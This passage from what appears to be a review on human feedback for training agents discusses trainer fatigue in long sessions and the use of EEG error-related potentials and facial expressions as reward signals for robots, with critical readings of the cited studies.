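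The decline could have several causes, and each would affect a trainer's feedback differently. If trainers become worse at telling good moves from bad ones, their judgements will contain more random errors. If they become more reluctant to report a problem, they will let more mistakes pass, and their feedback will shift steadily towards approval or silence. If their minds wander, they will miss good and bad moves alike, and a program such as SABL may wrongly treat their silence as a judgement.

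Klein and Feltmate find frequent evidence of growing reluctance, but researchers still dispute how much people's ability to tell the difference declines. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still unsettled.

#### Reading mammograms for two hours

Performance does not always get worse with time. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists as they checked the mammograms of more than a million women. They worked at their own pace and took breaks when they wished. Their cancer detection rate did not fall over the course of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours.

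But their judgements did change. They called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case. They also became faster, from about 74 seconds per case to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the specialists became less willing to report a possible cancer, which in this case mainly spared healthy women unnecessary tests. The change partly reversed after a break.

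A similar change in a robot's trainer would cause problems for programs that assume the trainer's standards are fixed. People who train robots also lack some of the specialists' advantages, because they are rarely experts and the agent sets the pace in live training.

#### Labelling tweets for ten weeks

Agreement between people who label text can fall substantially during a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The main work ran from mid-March to late May. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.

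As the work went on, two of the three students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention. All three got faster, but speed did not explain the disagreements. Agreement fell most steeply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. In the later batches, which overlapped with tests and deadlines, they worked at increasingly different times.

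Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the fall in agreement. Three people labelled the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they were probably working side by side and may have talked. If they did, agreement was unusually high at the beginning, and part of the later fall came from working apart.

### Most sessions end too soon

Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals after about half an hour. Most experiments with people who train agents are over by then.

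| Experiment | Length of feedback session | Judgements per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bignold and colleagues | One attempt at mountain car | About 9 |
| Yu and colleagues, progress estimates and performance ratings | A few short tasks | 10 per task before the workload questionnaire |
| GUIDE | 10 minutes per game | About 1,200 recorded ratings |
| Coroiu and colleagues | Up to 15 minutes | 5 or 9 |
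| Deep TAMER in Bowling | 15 minutes, after 10 of practice | About 700 |
| The button study | About 30 minutes | 200 |
| Rating clips or choosing between them | 30 minutes for each method | About 420 ratings |

The low workload scores in some of these studies, including those for rating clips with R4, apply only to sessions of this kind. They do not show how demanding the same work would be after three hours or on the tenth day.

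A few experiments lasted longer. Each Pac-Man run in the study of early and late advice took 1 to 1.5 hours, the Tetris players with bar graphs could train for a week, and Cobot collected feedback for five months. But the agents in these studies were learning, so a drop in feedback would not by itself show that the trainers were tired.

Researchers therefore do not know how long a person can evaluate an agent before the judgements get worse, whether the main change is random error or growing leniency, or how much a break would help. They also do not know whether a slider that needs constant attention tires people sooner than an occasional button press.

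In the button study, most workers rated the repeated clips more favourably the second time, a shift in the same direction as the mammogram specialists'. But two rounds in half an hour could not separate the effect of fatigue from that of getting used to the task. A longer study could do so by repeating some of the clips every half hour for an afternoon and giving half of the participants breaks.

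## Brain signals as feedback that needs no button

Most trainers so far have had to press a button, move a mouse or answer a question. But when people notice a mistake, their brains respond within a fraction of a second, whether or not they act on it. An electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded through electrodes on the scalp, can show this response as a small change in voltage called an error-related potential. If a program could detect the response reliably, a person could train a robot just by watching it.

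### From a voltage to a reward

Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, describe the brain's typical response to a mistake as a dip in voltage after about 200 milliseconds, a rise at about 300 and another dip at about 400. This shape is clear only in an average over many mistakes. Poole and Lee illustrate it with an average of 185 trials from one person. A robot that learns as it goes needs feedback on each action, but blinks and unrelated brain activity can hide the response in a single recording.

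Researchers therefore train a program called a decoder on recordings that follow correct and wrong actions. For each new recording, the decoder estimates the probability p that the person has just seen a mistake. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a study from November, add this estimate to the task's own reward:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

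The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α at 0.3, an action loses 0.12 if the decoder's estimated probability of a mistake is 90%, and gains 0.09 if it is 20%. When the decoder can't distinguish a mistake from a correct action, its output is p = 0.5, which adds nothing.

Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (December 2025), uses 1 − p instead, which is 0.5 higher at every step. This could create one of Knox and Stone's positive circuits in a task that ends at success, but attempts in the thesis lasted 1,000 steps, so the formula may have caused no problem there.

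### When most alarms are false

Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions, 10% of them are mistakes, and the decoder correctly identifies 75% of the mistakes and 75% of the correct actions.

| | Decoder reports a mistake | Decoder reports no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mistakes | 75 | 25 |
| 900 correct actions | 225 | 675 |

Of the 300 alarms the decoder raises, only 75, or a quarter, are real. Earlier in training, when half of the robot's actions might be mistakes, three quarters of the alarms would be real. The alarms become less reliable as the robot improves, even if the decoder works just as well. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), people watched devices that learned from their brain signals. The decoders' average accuracy was between 72.5% and 74.3% in three experiments and held steady as the devices made fewer errors,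 but the share of alarms that were false probably still grew.

If a robot stopped at every alarm, three out of four stops would be needless. Learning from the average of many signals works better. If the decoder's estimate is always either 0.25 or 0.75, a correct action earns +0.25 three quarters of the time and −0.25 otherwise, before weighting. The average is +0.125 for a correct action and −0.125 for a mistake, so with enough repetitions the robot can distinguish the two. But averaging works only if the decoder's errors are random. If every fast movement startles people and the decoder classifies their reaction as a response to a mistake, the robot will learn to avoid fast movements, however many signals it collects.

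### Nobody watched the robot arm

In both 2025 studies, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal. The researchers replayed brain recordings of twelve people from a public dataset instead of having anyone watch the arm learn. Both studies cite Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, for the dataset. The twelve people had watched a NAO robot turn its head towards or away from a square on a screen.

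Kim, Shin and Jang trained one decoder per person, using the recordings of the other eleven. They then trained the arm for 250,000 steps with different weights for the brain signal.

| Weight α | Successful attempts | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

With weights from 0.1 to 0.3, the arm also learned faster than with the task reward alone. At 0.3, it did so with nearly all twelve decoders, including some with only moderate accuracy, although the paper gives no accuracy figures. At 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also succeeded least often, perhaps because the noisy signal made it too cautious.

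These differences are uncertain because the success rates had standard deviations of around 40 percentage points and the paper reports no significance tests. Of the weights up to 0.4, only 0.3 had fewer collisions than the task reward alone, although the paper concludes that small to moderate weights reduced collisions.

Kim's thesis covers the same experiment as a July 2025 paper, Kim, Shin and Lee's *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, so the two are not independent evidence. The arm trained for 150,000 steps. Most decoders were 70% to 90% accurate. For comparison, another version of the arm learned from a detailed handwritten reward for staying close to an ideal path.

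| Part of training | Task reward only | With brain signals | With detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle third | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Last third | 0% | 39% | 54% |

Kim calls the results with brain signals and with the detailed reward comparable, but the gap in the last third is 15 percentage points. The thesis tested weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. In the November study, however, 0.5 was too high, possibly because the arm in the thesis almost never succeeded with the task reward alone, so there was little task reward for a strong brain signal to outweigh. The thesis also doesn't give the exact formula for combining the two rewards, so its weights may be on a different scale.

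#### How did the recordings fit the arm's movements?

A bigger problem is that the papers do not explain how the program chose which recording to play after which movement. If it played a "mistake" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the simulation must already have had a rule for recognising mistakes. The experiments would then show how much noise the learning algorithm can tolerate, but not that people's brains can supply the judgements. If the program played the recordings in their original order regardless of what the arm did, the signal contained no information about the arm. The November paper describes the recordings as "streamed sequentially", which does not settle the question.

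The decoders may also have had help that they would not get from a real robot's trainer. About a third of a second after NAO's head began to turn, a green or red frame showed participants whether the turn was right. The thesis used two seconds of each recording, so its decoders could use people's reactions to the frame as well as to the robot. Even so, an accuracy of 70% may be less impressive than it sounds, because NAO turned the wrong way in about 35% of trials, and a decoder that never reported a mistake would be right about 65% of the time.

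Ehrlich and Cheng reached an average accuracy of 69.0% for the robot and 90.6% when a cursor on the screen replaced it and everything else stayed the same. Decoders trained on one of these tasks did significantly worse on the other, and Ehrlich and Cheng advise recalibrating a decoder before reusing it for a new task. A decoder trained on head turns might therefore work poorly for someone watching a robot arm.

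### Experiments with live trainers

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), an older study, provides better evidence that people can train a robot this way. Seven people used hand gestures of their own choice to direct a real robot arm, which had to learn whether each gesture meant left, right or forward. The robot's only reward came from their brain signals. It received 1 if the decoder found no sign of a mistake and 0 if it did.

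The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on mistakes and on correct actions, was 90%. Over 60 attempts per person, the robot chose the right action about 92% of the time. The researchers had already trained it briefly on another person's gestures with perfect simulated feedback. In a similar experiment with a simulated robot, errors were significantly less common in the second half of the session.

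The averages hide large differences between people. For one person using the real robot, the decoder detected only half of the mistakes but recognised 96% of the correct actions. For another using the simulated robot, it detected every mistake but recognised only 73% of the correct actions. If 10% of a robot's actions were mistakes, about 58% of the mistakes the decoder reported for the first person would be real, compared with 29% for the second. The second decoder has the higher balanced accuracy (86% compared with 73%), but the first would be less likely to interrupt a robot after a correct action.

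Vukelić and colleagues compared brain signals with key presses. Three people trained a simulated robot arm by watching it, and three others pressed "y" or "n" to judge its moves. The arm learned about equally well from both, but with so few people, even a large difference could go unnoticed. The judgements were also unusually easy, because a green arrow showed the correct move in advance.

According to Poole and Lee, other researchers used brain signals to infer which of two clips a person preferred. The program picked one clip at random, and an error-related potential meant it had picked the wrong one. Although the decoder was only 67% accurate, for most participants agents learned almost as well as they did from explicit choices. In a separate navigation task, brain signals generally helped when decoding accuracy was above 65% and worked worst near 60%. A later version of that method asked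 for feedback only when the robot's choice of action was uncertain, and improved learning even with accuracies between 55% and 60%.

### A steadier delay, but a long setup

An error-related potential occurs at a fairly constant interval after a person recognises a mistake, and Poole and Lee say it takes a second or less to capture. This should make credit assignment easier than with button presses, for which researchers have assumed delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. However, the person may recognise the mistake well after the robot begins to make it. The arm in the 2017 study took 1.5 to 2 seconds to complete a movement, and Kim, Kirchner and colleagues did not know when during that time people noticed that it was going the wrong way, so they had to run a preliminary analysis to find the best part of the recording to use.

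Their participants also spent much longer preparing the decoder than training the robot. Each person first spent 48 minutes watching 360 robot actions, 40 of them deliberately wrong, and then 12 minutes giving feedback on 60 actions. Workers in the button study gave 200 judgements in half an hour with no calibration. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* describes a longer preparation, in which each person watched 540 actions. Brain signals could still save effort over many sessions if the decoder kept working, but Poole and Lee note that the signals change over time and with the task, so the decoder may need recalibrating.

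The equipment also causes practical problems. The researchers in the 2017 study had to exclude one participant because the electrode cap had slipped. Vukelić and colleagues used dry electrodes, which need no gel and are quicker to set up, but still asked people to save blinking, eye movements and teeth grinding for the breaks as far as possible. Sitting still and trying not to blink also takes effort, although it leaves the hands free.

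Brain signals also don't remove the need to pay attention, since a mistake that nobody notices produces no useful signal. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies, with average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. In one, people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and a heavier mental workload weakened their response when the robot stopped unexpectedly. In another, the response weakened in people who became bored. The signal may therefore be least reliable for the busy or tired trainers who would benefit most from not having to press a button.

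### Reading the trainer's face

A camera is much easier to set up than an electrode cap. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 561 museum visitors trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys while a camera filmed them. The researchers analysed 498 of the sessions and trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a key press gave positive or negative feedback. They tested the network on people who were not in its training data.

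| What trainers experienced | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% |
| Told that the agent would also learn from their expressions | 70% |
| Saw how their agent ranked against those of family or friends | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. The network did better when people exaggerated their expressions, but exaggerating them for a robot is a deliberate act, much like pressing a button.

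During the sessions, the agents learned only from the key presses. Afterwards, the researchers replayed the recordings and trained new agents on the network's predictions. In the first three groups, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the last group, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on perfect "good" or "bad" labels taken from the actual key presses. Agents trained on those perfect labels did not recover from a decline partway through training, while agents trained on the full key-press signal, in which several presses could add up, did.

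The network was also given only moments when the trainer had pressed a key, so it didn't have to classify whether an expression was feedback at all. Without the key presses, it would have to distinguish a smile at Mario's jump from a smile at a relative across the room.
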